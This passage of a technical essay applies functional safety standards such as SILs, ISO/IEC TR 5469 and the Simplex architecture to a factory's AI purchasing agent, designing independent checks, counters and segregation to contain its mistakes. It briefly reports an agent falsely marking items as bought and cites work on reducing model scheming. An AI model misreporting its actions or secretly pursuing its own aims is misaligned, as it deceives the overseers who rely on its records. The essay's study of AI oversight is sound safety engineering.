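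The calculation is also too pessimistic because it treats every missed deadline for free cancellation as a total loss. Jahanian's own method is for functions, such as smoke extraction in a road tunnel, that limit the damage after a hazardous event, where outcomes can vary in severity. The analyst estimates how often each outcome occurs and either compares each frequency with the limit for that outcome, or multiplies each frequency by the outcome's cost and compares the sum with a single limit.

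Suppose every bad order is worth 300,000 euros, the comparison is independent after all, and the first check misses one attempt in 20. Then 0.1 bad orders a year reach the cancellation stage. If the company cancels 90 percent of them free of charge, cancels 8 percent for the fee of 45,000 euros, and cannot cancel the other 2 percent, it loses the full value of an order once in 500 years on average. Its average loss, including fees, is 0.1 × (0.08 × 45,000 + 0.02 × 300,000), or 960 euros a year.

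### Why the same check can be SIL 1 or SIL 2

Two attempts a year count as high demand, so the low demand band is strictly the wrong one. In high demand mode, the company compares the tolerable frequency directly with the hourly bands:

0.01 a year ÷ 8,760 hours = 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This lies in the SIL 1 band and in performance level c.

A single check can meet both figures. Suppose it fails silently 0.01 times a year and the company tests it every year. A failure can happen at any time between two tests, so it stays hidden for half a year on average. The check is therefore out of order for 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of the time, which equals the allowed probability of failure on demand. Its failure frequency of 0.01 a year also equals the allowed hourly rate.

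The labels differ because only the low demand method uses the demand rate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that this method derives the allowed probability from the demand rate and the tolerable frequency, so twice as many demands halve the allowed probability. The high demand method assumes that a demand will soon follow any failure, and therefore that every dangerous failure leads to a hazardous event.

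*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) notes that the two sets of bands differ by a factor of 10,000. Because 10,000 hours is a little more than a year, they give about the same result at one demand a year, but their results diverge as demands become more frequent. With 20 attempts a year, the low demand method would require a failure probability of 0.0005, which is SIL 3, while the correct label would still be SIL 1. The figure for event A is also very close to a boundary. If the company tolerated one bad order in 120 years instead of 100, the high demand method would also give SIL 2.

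The label matters because stricter rules apply to higher levels. For example, *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets two tables in the current standard as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above. A vendor might therefore prefer to sell the check as SIL 1. That label would be correct under the definitions, but the buyer should still ask for the failure frequency, the assumed demand rate and the test interval.

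The high demand method can also understate a loss in purchasing. When the guard switch on a press fails, somebody will probably notice at the next dangerous movement, possibly because it injures someone. An unneeded order may go unnoticed until the goods arrive weeks later, and more bad orders can get through in the meantime. If there are 20 attempted bad orders a year and the failure stays hidden for six months, ten get through. The method counts this as one dangerous failure, but the ten orders cost the company more than 2.5 million euros.

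### Who decides what loss is tolerable

The tolerable frequency of once in 100 years was an assumption, and IEC 61508 gives little help in replacing it. The standard bases tolerable risk on the "current values of society". Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that it doesn't say who accepts the risk or how to find out what these values are. When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads, and people still drove. If driving despite these deaths counts as accepting the risk, the roads were safe by the standard's definition, and police campaigns to reduce the deaths went against the values of society.

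The required reliability is easier to set when the company's own money is at risk, because the company can compare the cost of protection with the loss it prevents. If each unneeded order costs 250,000 euros, one order in ten years means an average loss of 25,000 euros a year. One in 100 years means 2,500 euros a year, and one in 1,000 years means 250. Going from one order in ten years to one in 100 is therefore worth up to 22,500 euros a year, but the next tenfold improvement is worth only 2,250. If each tenfold improvement costs 10,000 euros a year, the company should stop at one order in 100 years.

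British law sets a stricter rule for protection against injury, requiring companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a company may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A manufacturer that risks only its own money has no such duty to spend more on protection than it saves.

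But an average is a poor guide if one loss could ruin the company. A manufacturer that would go bankrupt over a single order for 300,000 euros should aim to make such an order much rarer than once in 100 years. Its bankruptcy would also harm employees and suppliers who had no say in the decision. According to Feakins and colleagues, the people affected should help to decide how much risk remains, and a named risk owner then accepts it or pays for more protection. For the purchasing agent, the owner should probably be the finance director rather than the team that runs the software. No table gives the right number, and *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) finds that people have generally not worked out well enough which AI risks are tolerable.

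The company also needs a target for delays. The probability of failure on demand counts only dangerous failures, so a check that blocked every large order forever would have a perfect score against event A. Suppose the factory really needs 30 large orders a year, and the check delays one in 100 of them for so long that the production line stops for a day. This costs 0.3 × 80,000 = 24,000 euros a year on average, almost ten times the 2,500 euros that event A still costs. Making the check more reliable against bad orders would waste money until the company has dealt with the delays.

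### Errors in software do not occur at random

The calculations so far treat failures of the check as random. This works well for hardware such as relays, which wear out, because a manufacturer that has sold thousands of them knows roughly how many fail each year. But Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that software failures are systematic, so the same conditions produce the same failure every time.

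For example, a programmer might write the check to examine each line of an order but not the total. An order with two lines of 150,000 euros will then always pass, although it commits the company to 300,000. Repeating the yearly test with a single-line order will never reveal this fault, and a second copy of the check on another server will have the same fault.

A fault like this can still have a measurable frequency, because two-line orders arrive irregularly. If one bad order in 200 has this form, the check fails for a bad order with a probability of 0.005. But this probability depends on the orders as much as on the check. If the agent starts to combine orders to save on delivery, most bad orders may have several lines, and the probability may rise to 0.5 without any change to the check.

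IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows a company to claim that a safety function meets its numerical target once the company has fulfilled all the standard's requirements. For software, a SIL is therefore mainly a set of working methods, which become more rigorous at higher levels. A company that builds its check in a few days and then calculates 0.005 from server failures has not achieved the SIL, even though its figure meets the target.

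Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and sees even greater difficulties with machine learning, where models are larger and less predictable. If the check itself uses a language model, the company can estimate from tests how often it misses bad orders, but it has no failure statistics like those for relays. How much testing such an estimate requires is a separate problem.

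### Demands that arrive together or change overnight

The demand rate is just as uncertain. One mistake can cause several wrong orders at once, whereas "twice a year" suggests two separate mistakes several months apart. For example, if someone enters next year's sales forecast with an extra zero, the agent may try to place eight large orders in one morning. If the check failed independently on each order with a probability of 0.005, it would be very unlikely to miss more than one. But all eight might go to the same buyer, who looks at the same forecast and confirms every one, and the company would then lose at least 2 million euros in a day.

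An average doesn't show whether bad orders come together or separately. Eight at once every four years and two separate ones every year both average two a year, but the company may be able to survive only the second pattern. The running total on the hazard list should therefore have its own, lower tolerable frequency, and the buyer should have to confirm the need using a source other than the forecast.

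A press also makes roughly the same number of strokes every year, so its demand rate changes slowly. An agent's demand rate can change overnight with a new model, new instructions or a new tool. If an update raises the number of attempts from two a year to 20, a check with a fixed 0.005 probability of failure lets through one bad order every ten years instead of one every 100, even though the check is unchanged and still passes all its tests.

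The company may not notice the change for some time, because attempts are rare among the roughly 4,200 orders the agent places each month. At two attempts a year, the chance of a month without any is 85 percent. At 20 a year, it is still about 19 percent. A first month without attempts after an update is therefore weak evidence that the rate has stayed the same.

Common measures of agents' behaviour are useful here but don't give the demand rate directly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists the policy violation rate, which is how often an agent breaks its rules, and the human intervention rate, which is how often a supervisor has to approve, reverse or correct an action. The first includes trivial violations, and the second includes large orders that the factory needed. To get the demand rate for event A, the company has to count the held orders that turned out to be unneeded. It should count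 them separately for each version of the model and set a number at which it stops and recalculates. Until it has enough data on a new version, it would be prudent to assume a higher rate than before or lower the agent's spending limit.

### Criticism of safety integrity levels

Safety engineers argued about SILs long before anyone wanted to apply them to AI. Probably the most serious objection is that a SIL stands for both a failure rate and a set of development methods, without showing that the methods achieve that rate. SIL 3 allows a tenth of the failure rate of SIL 2, but software developed with the stricter methods doesn't necessarily fail a tenth as often. The IEC itself says that its requirements for systematic faults are based on experience and judgement.

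Lundteigen replies that the number and the level serve different purposes. A probability of failure helps engineers calculate the required risk reduction, but a programmer can't use it to decide how to write or review the software. It also leaves out some types of failure and depends on uncertain data and assumptions. The level makes up for this by requiring more effort in design, testing and procedures when the risk is greater. This is a good reason to have levels, and a company may well want to put more effort into the check for event A than into one for office supplies. But the company would still lack the evidence about failure rates.

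Another objection is that analysts can reach different levels for the same risk. The input to a risk graph is partly a matter of opinion, and moving one input by a single category can change the result by a whole level. Jahanian notes that an overestimate leads to unnecessary costs and an underestimate makes the system less safe. Defenders can answer that the procedure at least makes people write down their assumptions, so others can dispute them. In the factory, a reviewer who expects the agent to make ten attempts a year instead of two can change that number in the calculation and see that the allowed probability falls to 0.001.

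### Proposals for integrity levels for AI

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that AI needs no new way of choosing a level. The analysis treats any control system as a black box and considers only the consequences of its mistakes, so it applies equally to relays and neural networks. This argument is convincing for setting the target, since the calculation for event A used no information about how the agent or the check works. It is much less helpful for showing that an AI system meets the target, because the required methods assume conventional software.

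Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), all at the train manufacturer Alstom, consider the gap very wide. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, they write that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80 to 99 percent, which falls short of the hourly rates in the SIL bands. But comparing an accuracy with an hourly rate requires knowing how many decisions the model makes per hour. An obstacle detector that judged one image a second with 99 percent accuracy would make 36 mistakes an hour, which is far too many. If an agent attempted two unneeded large orders a year, a model that caught 99 percent of them would miss one every 50 years on average, which is only a factor of two from the target.

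The more worrying problem for purchasing is that the 99 percent would be measured on familiar kinds of orders. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that even very good models remain vulnerable to data unlike any they have seen, and a bad order may be that kind of data.

*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) combines the SIL with the complexity of the task that the AI component performs. A more complex task then calls for more demanding development and verification, even if the risk is the same. In the factory, a model that reads the total from a scanned order would need less scrutiny than one that judges whether the factory needs the goods. This addresses a weakness of the black-box view, but like the original levels, it sets how much development and verification work is required and doesn't prove a failure rate.

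IEC's draft third edition is more cautious. According to a note in its scope, the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs AI software. A server with a SIL rating may run the model's calculations correctly every time and still produce a wrong answer.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (July 2026) tries to estimate the remaining risk for agents directly. It notes that methods such as STPA explain how a failure can happen but don't yield a number, while most quantitative methods don't model what happens between the threat and the loss. Its framework traces the path of a failure through the layers of a system and then estimates the risk along that path, with examples from warehouse robots and banking agents. This could help with the shared forecast in the factory, because the path would show that both the agent and the comparison depend on it. The estimate would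 still need figures for how often the forecast is wrong.

Feakins and colleagues apply the idea to safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They see a possible counterpart to SILs in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, which specify the capabilities that require safeguards. SILs are usually based on industry standards, whereas the developers set these levels themselves under voluntary commitments. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the long-standing reservations about SILs but think that equivalent standards for frontier AI could make the developers' safety process and metrics clearer.

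The analogy is loose, because the developers' levels are based on what a model can do, while a SIL is based on how much one safety function has to reduce one risk. A factory therefore can't use the safety level of its agent's model to work out how reliable its order check must be. Feakins and colleagues also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. SIL 1 begins at a tenfold risk reduction. But these percentages come from tests of the model's own behaviour, so the drop is closer to a lower demand rate than to the reliability of a separate protective function.

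Feakins and colleagues also point out that the usual risk calculation fails if the possible harm is unlimited, as in a catastrophe that threatens humanity, because even a tiny probability then gives an enormous risk. The factory can avoid this problem by limiting the harm. If its bank refuses any payment above 500,000 euros and its contracts make larger orders invalid without a director's signature, the worst single order has a known cost, and the company can decide how often it could afford to lose that much.

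## What the standards let a machine-learned component do

The target for event A, the unneeded order above 250,000 euros, does not specify which component must meet it. The company could try to show that the purchasing agent almost never attempts such an order, or assume very little about the agent and rely on a separate check. The standards allow much less credit for a learned component than its record might suggest, even if the vendor can show that the record is excellent.

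The most detailed guidance on this is TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety that ISO/IEC published in January 2024. Its advice is not binding, but Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts and other outside organisations use such documents to judge what the profession considers good practice. TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and conventional safety functions for equipment that an AI system controls. The factory's check on large orders most resembles the last of these.

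### Technology classes I to III

ISO/IEC sort AI technology into three classes, depending on whether engineers have methods for making it safe enough, regardless of how capable it is. The examples below apply the definitions to the factory.

| Class | What engineers can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards | a reorder formula with parameters that an engineer has checked |
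| II | meet the existing standards in part and close the gap with additional methods | a small model that forecasts the use of seals from the factory's own records |
| III | neither of these, because nobody knows methods that would reduce the risk enough | a general language model that reads suppliers' emails and decides what to buy |

In the terms of TR 5469, the formula in the fixed reorder rule for seals is the model, and the daily use, delivery time and margin are its parameters. An engineer can explain each parameter, so the rule belongs to class I. It could stay in that class even if a learning algorithm had derived the parameters from old records, provided that engineers then analysed and verified them.

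Nobody can do this for a neural network with billions of parameters, but the software that runs the network is ordinary code. ISO/IEC give the example of C++ libraries, which engineers can review under IEC 61508, while the deep learning model that uses them is more likely to be class II or III. A certificate for a vendor's runtime software is therefore no evidence that the model will buy the right parts.

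For class II, engineers need additional methods, such as comparing the training data with the hazard analysis, simulating rare situations, or testing enough cases to support a target failure rate. A programmer who corrects one rule in conventional software can usually test that rule separately, but retraining a learned model to correct one behavior can change others. If the factory retrains its forecasting model with more data about the August shutdown, the December forecasts may change too, and the factory has to test those again.

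### Usage levels A1 to D

The same model can be harmless in one role and critical in another, so ISO/IEC also classify what the AI is used for. The factory examples again apply their criteria.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | a model that releases or blocks large orders by itself |
| A2 | part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | a model that looks for faults in the order check and alerts an engineer |
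| B1 | used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | a model that writes the code of an automatic order check |
| B2 | used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | a model that writes the code of a display for buyers |
| C | outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | an agent whose mistakes determine how often the order check has to act |
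| D | outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | an agent that works behind limits it cannot change |

ISO/IEC then combine the classes and levels in a table, which gives the same answer for all levels from A1 to C.

| | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | existing risk reduction concepts apply | existing concepts apply, with additional requirements | no adequate methods known | only before operation |
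| Level D | existing concepts apply | existing concepts apply | existing concepts apply | also possible during operation |

The company may therefore use Class III technology only at level D, because the safety function there works without the model and regardless of what the model does.

ISO/IEC present the table as an example classification and limit their verdict on class III to what was known at publication. The classes depend on what engineers can demonstrate, so a new verification method could move language models into class II, but the large gains in their capability since January 2024 do not.

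The table doesn't show whether the restriction on learning covers an agent that keeps notes. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed until the vendor releases a new version, but notes can change what the agent does before then. If it writes down that a supplier always delivers late, it may order from someone else next week. ISO/IEC are concerned that a system that keeps changing will move away from the behaviour that engineers tested, and notes can have this effect too. At levels A1 to C, a company should probably freeze the agent's notes and instructions along with the model, and test every update from the vendor as a new component.

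### Class II or class III for the purchasing agent

A vendor could make a reasonable case for class II. An order consists of a part, a quantity, a supplier, a price and a date, so it is much easier to check than a video of a busy road. The factory also has years of old orders for testing. ISO/IEC accept that absolute proof is sometimes impossible. They suggest deriving an acceptable failure rate from the goals for the whole system, then showing statistically that the component meets it. The vendor could offer such tests as the additional methods that class II requires.

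But the methods have to achieve the necessary risk reduction, which is large for this agent. Without a separate check, the agent could be allowed to attempt at most one unneeded large order in every 5 million orders, the number the factory would place in a hundred years at its current rate. The old orders also don't include misleading emails that suppliers will send in the future.

Many of the methods for class II also depend on the training data. A factory that trains its own forecasting model can check whether the records include a strike, a shutdown and a sudden doubling of output. If it rents a general language model, it usually can't inspect the training data, which the developer didn't collect with the factory's hazards in mind. Even full access would not be enough. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2022) reports that a group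 in Cambridge changed the order of the same training data and got networks that behaved differently.

The agent also writes emails to suppliers, so its output is broader than the order form. These emails can reveal a price limit or commit the company to something the form has no field for.

Class III therefore fits the agent as a whole better. Class II is easier to justify when the job is smaller or the required risk reduction is lower. For example, the company might use a model as a second layer of protection that needs to catch only nine in ten bad orders. It could test this with a few hundred realistic bad orders, but it would still have to show that they resemble the ones the agent will produce.

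If the company remains unsure, class III is the safer assumption, because wrongly assigning the agent to class II could leave the company relying on protection that it doesn't have, while the opposite mistake adds a separate check that it might not have needed.

### The usage level for each event

The company also has to decide the agent's usage level, which may differ between events A and B. In event A, the agent proposes a large order and a separate check holds the order back. Level C may apply here, because ISO/IEC give AI that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system" as an example of that level, and each unneeded large order the agent attempts is a demand on the check. The agent is not part of the check, which would otherwise suggest level D.

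Read strictly, this would put almost any AI controller into level C, because a controller's mistakes are what its protective system has to deal with. A class III model could then never control anything hazardous, even with a perfect protective system. This is hard to reconcile with the scope of TR 5469, which includes conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. A more sensible reading is that the agent reaches level D if the company's safety argument holds no matter how often the agent makes mistakes.

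The earlier calculation doesn't meet this condition, because it assumes two attempts a year. The company can change that with a counter outside the agent. Suppose the counter withdraws the agent's authority to place large orders for the rest of the year once buyers have rejected two of them as unneeded. If the check misses each attempt independently with a probability q of 0.005, the expected number of bad orders that get through before the second rejection is

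2 × q ÷ (1 − q) = 2 × 0.005 ÷ 0.995 ≈ 0.01

This is the company's target of one in 100 years, and it holds whether the agent would otherwise make two attempts a year or 200. After a withdrawal, buyers have to place the remaining large orders themselves, but the factory needs only about 30 large orders a year.

The counter can't reveal a fault that makes the check miss the same kind of order every time. If the check always overlooks orders split into two lines, for example, buyers never reject them and the counter never changes. The company has to find such faults by examining the check.

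Event B, the production line stopping for lack of a part, is harder to protect against without the agent, because the agent's daily orders keep the essential parts in stock. If no person or other system would order a missing seal, the agent itself maintains the safe state. It then performs the safety function at level A1, and ISO/IEC know of no adequate methods for class III at that level.

To move the agent to level D for event B, the factory needs another way to keep the line supplied, such as the reorder rule with a buyer for exceptions. This has to work even if the agent orders nothing, which the factory could test by taking the agent out of service for a week. The factory can therefore rely on a class III agent for better prices or less paperwork, but it must be able to get essential parts without the agent.

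Segregation also has to cover information. ISO/IEC mention a "sandbox" or "hypervisor", which are ways of isolating software on a computer. A stock check on its own server is still not independent if it reads a list of open orders that the agent can edit. The agent Vendo marked items as bought when nobody had bought them, and such an entry would hide the gap that the check is supposed to find. The check should take its open orders from the suppliers' confirmations. For the same reason, a buyer who has to confirm a large order shouldn't rely on the agent's explanation of why the factory needs it.

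### A numerical limit on credit for the agent

Under Part 1 of IEC 61508 (2010 edition), a company that doesn't want to treat a control system as safety-related may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for it. The company must support the rate it claims with data and keep the control system separate from the safety-related systems.

The rule applies to any kind of control system, including one that has worked perfectly for years. Carried over to the purchasing agent, it gives

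10⁻⁵ per hour × 8,760 hours = 0.0876 a year

or one unneeded large order in about 11 years. The company tolerates one in 100 years, so something other than the agent would still have to reduce the risk by a factor of almost nine. By this rule, the factory needs separate protection against event A however good the agent becomes. The assumed two attempts a year are about 23 times more frequent than the limit, so the rule would allow that figure if the factory had data to support it.

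The limit is the upper end of the SIL 1 band. A company that wants to claim more can designate the control system as safety-related, but it must then meet the requirements for such systems, which puts the agent back at level A1.

### Ladkin's objection that a controller is not an oracle

The classification relies on TR 5469's description of AI systems, which Ladkin thinks is wrong. In the wording he quotes, the capability of AI comes from a model, which holds knowledge about the application, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce, for example, a prediction. Ladkin calls such a model an oracle because other software queries it. He agrees that some systems work this way, such as a theorem prover that calls a separate procedure for arithmetic.

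Ladkin's counterexample is the NF-15B, a modified fighter aircraft that NASA flew in the early 2000s. Its adaptive control system interpreted what the pilot wanted and found a combination of control surfaces and engine thrust to achieve it, even when some surfaces no longer worked. The neural network helped produce commands that changed the aircraft's motion, and sensors measured the new motion and fed the result back into the controller. He concludes that TR 5469 doesn't fit the architecture of adaptive controllers and doesn't adequately address their safety.

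The purchasing agent is much closer to the aircraft's controller than to an oracle, because its orders change the stock it sees later. Suppose it counts the seals on the shelf every morning and orders 200 more whenever there are 200 or fewer, without counting those already on order. The line uses 40 a day and delivery takes three working days.

| Morning | Delivered | Seals on the shelf | Agent's judgement | New order |
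|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 200 | stock is low | 200 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 160 | stock is low | 200 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 120 | stock is low | 200 |
| Thursday | 200 | 280 | stock is sufficient | none |
| Friday | 200 | 440 | stock is sufficient | none |
| Next Monday | 200 | 600 | stock is sufficient | none |

All six judgements about the shelf are correct, so the agent would get full marks on a test that treated it as an oracle. But the factory has bought 600 seals when it needed 200. A test can reveal the mistake only if it includes the effects of the agent's earlier orders.

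Ladkin's objection fits some parts of TR 5469 better than others. While a draft was out for review, he recalled having already made the objection in an April 2021 preprint, and the wording he quotes in 2024 differs from the published clause. The published clause describes a model and its parameters instead of an algorithm and a model, and says that the parameters hold the knowledge about the application's purpose. A neural controller fits this description quite well. The clause also lacks a sentence Ladkin criticises, which says that the algorithm plays no functional safety role. Elsewhere, TR 5469 discusses AI that makes automated decisions and ways to limit an AI controller's output.

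The objection still applies to the central diagram of TR 5469, in which an AI system acquires data, derives knowledge from the data and from people, and then processes inputs to generate outputs. ISO/IEC use these three stages to work out which properties a system should have and how to accept it. According to a note, the diagram leaves out the feedback loops of AI systems that are closely tied into decisions or "change the real-world situation". A purchasing agent fits both descriptions, so an analyst who uses the three stages should add the path from each order through the supplier and the warehouse back to the agent.

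For an oracle, Ladkin also suggests that the analyst instead find out which questions could lead to a hazard and whether the oracle answers them accurately. A controller has to be accurate for every input within its operating conditions. The factory could list the questions it asks a forecasting model, such as how many seals the line will use over the next ten days, but it could not list every email a supplier might send to an agent. This is another reason to keep the agent out of the safety function.

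There seems to be no published reply to Ladkin's argument. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) also investigated TR 5469 and were dissatisfied, as their title, *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*, suggests. The best answer to Ladkin may come from the specification due to build on TR 5469. Reynolds & Moore (2026), a functional safety company with an engineer in the responsible working group, expect the specification to enable AI-based decisions about the behaviour of robots. It would then at least cover AI systems that act, though not necessarily ones that keep learning in operation, as the NF-15B's did.

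### From advice to requirements

IEC is now adding the classes of TR 5469 to IEC 61508. In February 2025, it sent its national committees a voting draft of the third edition's definitions, which added "software technology classes" for AI. According to the draft scope of Part 1, the standard will apply to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It will not apply to class III software.

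A company therefore could not claim that a class III model performing a safety function conforms to the new edition. The standard concerns only safety-related systems, so a factory could still use a class III agent outside those systems and build the protection from conventional components.

The third edition adds little else about AI. IEC's summary of changes to Part 1 lists a clarification of the scope and references to external guidance. TS 22440, a three-part technical specification, is supposed to provide the detail.

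| Document | Content | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-1, third edition | general requirements | voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | requirements | registered in May 2024, still a project in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-2 | guidance | registered in May 2024, still a project in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 | examples of application | comment period on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026 |

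The third edition is at official stage 50.60, the last step before the decision to publish. It was still listed as in development in mid-November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects it in early 2027. TS 22440 is further behind. ISO/IEC had a committee draft of Part 3 in the spring, and the specification was still a draft when Reynolds & Moore held a webinar about it on 30 June 2026. None of the three parts appears to have been published since.

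If the third edition appears first, companies will have a route for class II that depends on an unfinished document. A factory that wanted to use its forecasting model in a safety function would have to wait, or agree on suitable methods with an assessor on the basis of TR 5469. That is awkward because the gap in existing standards was the reason for the project. The project's supporters argued in the original proposal, as published by BSI, the British standards body, that the lack of comprehensive requirements makes it hard for industries to adopt AI.

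TS 22440 will probably resemble TR 5469. The scope of Part 1 covers the same three uses of AI, and ISO/IEC intend it for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. The webinar's outline includes the abbreviations SWTC and AUL, which presumably stand for software technology class and AI usage level. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the specification and will also consider how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

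The group also has to decide how much to ask of AI in less critical roles. Kindermann (2025) writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that some people would prefer not to regulate risk reduction below SIL 1 too strongly. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs and works on the standard, is wary of developers who feed data into a system and are happy when it behaves well. He would ask them how they manage their requirements and versions, and what solid proof they have that the concept is valid. The same questions are useful for the checks on a purchasing agent's routine orders.

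Kindermann also describes how the burden of justification could reverse. At present, an engineer who used AI in a safety function would have to explain after an accident why they took that risk, but one day an engineer might have to explain why they didn't use AI that could have prevented the accident. He notes that some people think this has already happened for simpler applications, while others think it never will. For the factory, this is an argument for trying a learned model as an additional layer against bad orders, as long as the target doesn't depend on it.

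### Machinery, road vehicles, railways and autonomous systems

Industry standards differ in how fully they cover machine learning. ISO 13849-1:2023, the machinery standard, states in its software clause that AI "can be used" for the safety-related parts of control systems, but that the clause doesn't address the additional requirements this would need. In a June 2023 talk to engineers, the machinery safety consultant Doug Nix criticised the clause for allowing machine learning without giving any guidance on its use, and said the standard contains no validation requirements for systems that include it. A manufacturer could read the clause as permission to use AI, but would still have to find the evidence for a performance level elsewhere.

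The car industry has gone further with ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, which describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It draws on TR 5469 and focuses on machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks.

In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) consider most of the standard's technical content useful outside the car industry. They value it for treating AI as a separate problem instead of patching it into a conventional approach. A factory could borrow the standard's method of arguing from evidence about the data and the model. However, "unreasonable risk" in the car industry's standards means risk of injury to people, so the factory would have to define unacceptable loss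 for itself.

Railways are more cautious. The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, is due for an amendment on AI. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces the draft from April 2026, in which the railway committee adds guidance but no new technical requirements. The committee considers standards for AI in safety-critical areas too immature for anything else. It names four problems with machine learning in safety-related software that it is not yet confident anyone can solve, even with techniques now under development:

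- The training data may not include every situation that matters.
- Engineers can't see the structure of the trained software, so they don't know how much of it their tests have covered.
- It is hard to establish that the software has learned the correct function.
- Small deviations in the input can mislead the software, which has learned correlations and not causes.

All four apply to the purchasing agent. For example, it may have learned that orders go up every September, when the increase actually came from one customer's yearly contract. If that customer leaves, the agent may still order the parts.

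The draft is more open to AI as a development tool, such as for writing test cases or documentation. Under the draft, users of cloud-based tools should consider how to reproduce results if the tool changes or disappears, and should record the versions of models and data it depends on. The factory should do the same with a rented agent, because otherwise nobody can rerun the same version after a bad order to find out why it happened.

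IEEE 7009-2024, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, has the most relevant title, because it covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The project aimed to provide procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. Such a scale might suit a purchasing agent better than pass or fail, since blocking new orders prevents event A indefinitely but event B for only a few days. But the company would still have to define what failing safely means for its purchasing process.

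None of these documents deals specifically with agents that act only through contracts and messages. TR 5469 comes closest, with a warning about "software agents" that learn by exploring their environment. An agent connected to real suppliers would explore by placing binding orders. The factory can avoid this by letting the agent learn in a simulation or from old orders. This is sensible even at level D, where ISO/IEC allow learning during operation.

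IEEE 7009 is the easiest to extend to such agents, because autonomy doesn't require a physical machine. The standards for machinery, vehicles and railways are tied to their equipment. In a draft on the risks of machine learning in medical devices, ISO (2026) excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, the technology most purchasing agents are built on. A vendor can't yet obtain the evidence the factory needs by certifying the agent to any of these standards.

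## Building and testing an independent check on the agent's orders

At usage level D, the purchasing agent works behind a protective function independent of it, which the company still has to build. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an architecture that tolerates failures of the AI component is preferable to merely improving the component. TR 5469 describes three such architectures, which a designer can use alone or together.

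### A backup, a supervisor or a vote

A backup takes over when a monitor detects that the AI may be doing something unsafe. The backup uses no AI and may perform worse than the component it replaces. In the factory, the fixed reorder rule is the obvious backup, but the monitor is harder to build. A monitor can raise an alarm when the AI's inputs are unlike its training data or when its outputs cross a known boundary. The factory doesn't know what data its rented language model was trained on, so it has to monitor the orders. ISO/IEC add that the monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still reach a safe state. If the seals will last two days and delivery takes three, the reorder rule can no longer prevent a stoppage.

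A supervisor leaves the AI in control but confines its outputs to a safe range, for example with a limit of 20,000 euros per order. ISO/IEC warn that simple limits usually don't suit systems where the danger depends on the current state. An order for 200 seals is sensible when the shelf is nearly empty but wasteful when 600 are already on their way, so the supervisor needs data on stock and open orders.

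In the remaining architecture, several components do the same job and a voter compares their results. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, designed such a system for driverless freight trains. One channel looks for obstacles with a neural network and the other with conventional image processing. The voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. Three such pairs could keep the rate of missed obstacles below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, but only if the channels fail independently. Designers have to confirm this independence with a statistical test.

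A factory could have two different programs assess each order and release it only if both classify it as necessary. If each program wrongly rejects one needed order in 100, independently of the other, requiring both to agree delays almost two needed orders in 100, or about four a day.

Majority voting also makes programs hard to upgrade. If a company improves one of three voting programs, the other two outvote it, so the improvement has no effect. If it upgrades two and the upgrade contains a bug, the whole system fails. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) call this the upgrade paradox in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*.

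### The Simplex architecture

Sha and his colleagues proposed Simplex to resolve this paradox. They had seen factories keep outdated control software because any change might stop production. A line manager at one plant refused to install an improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to modify the code had shut the process down.

Simplex places a simple, trusted controller next to a complex one that nobody has fully verified. The complex controller runs the equipment only while the trusted part can still keep the equipment safe or hand it to the fallback. In a demonstration, the developers invited visitors to insert arbitrary bugs into the software that balanced an upright pendulum. The visitors could improve the pendulum's control but not make it worse.

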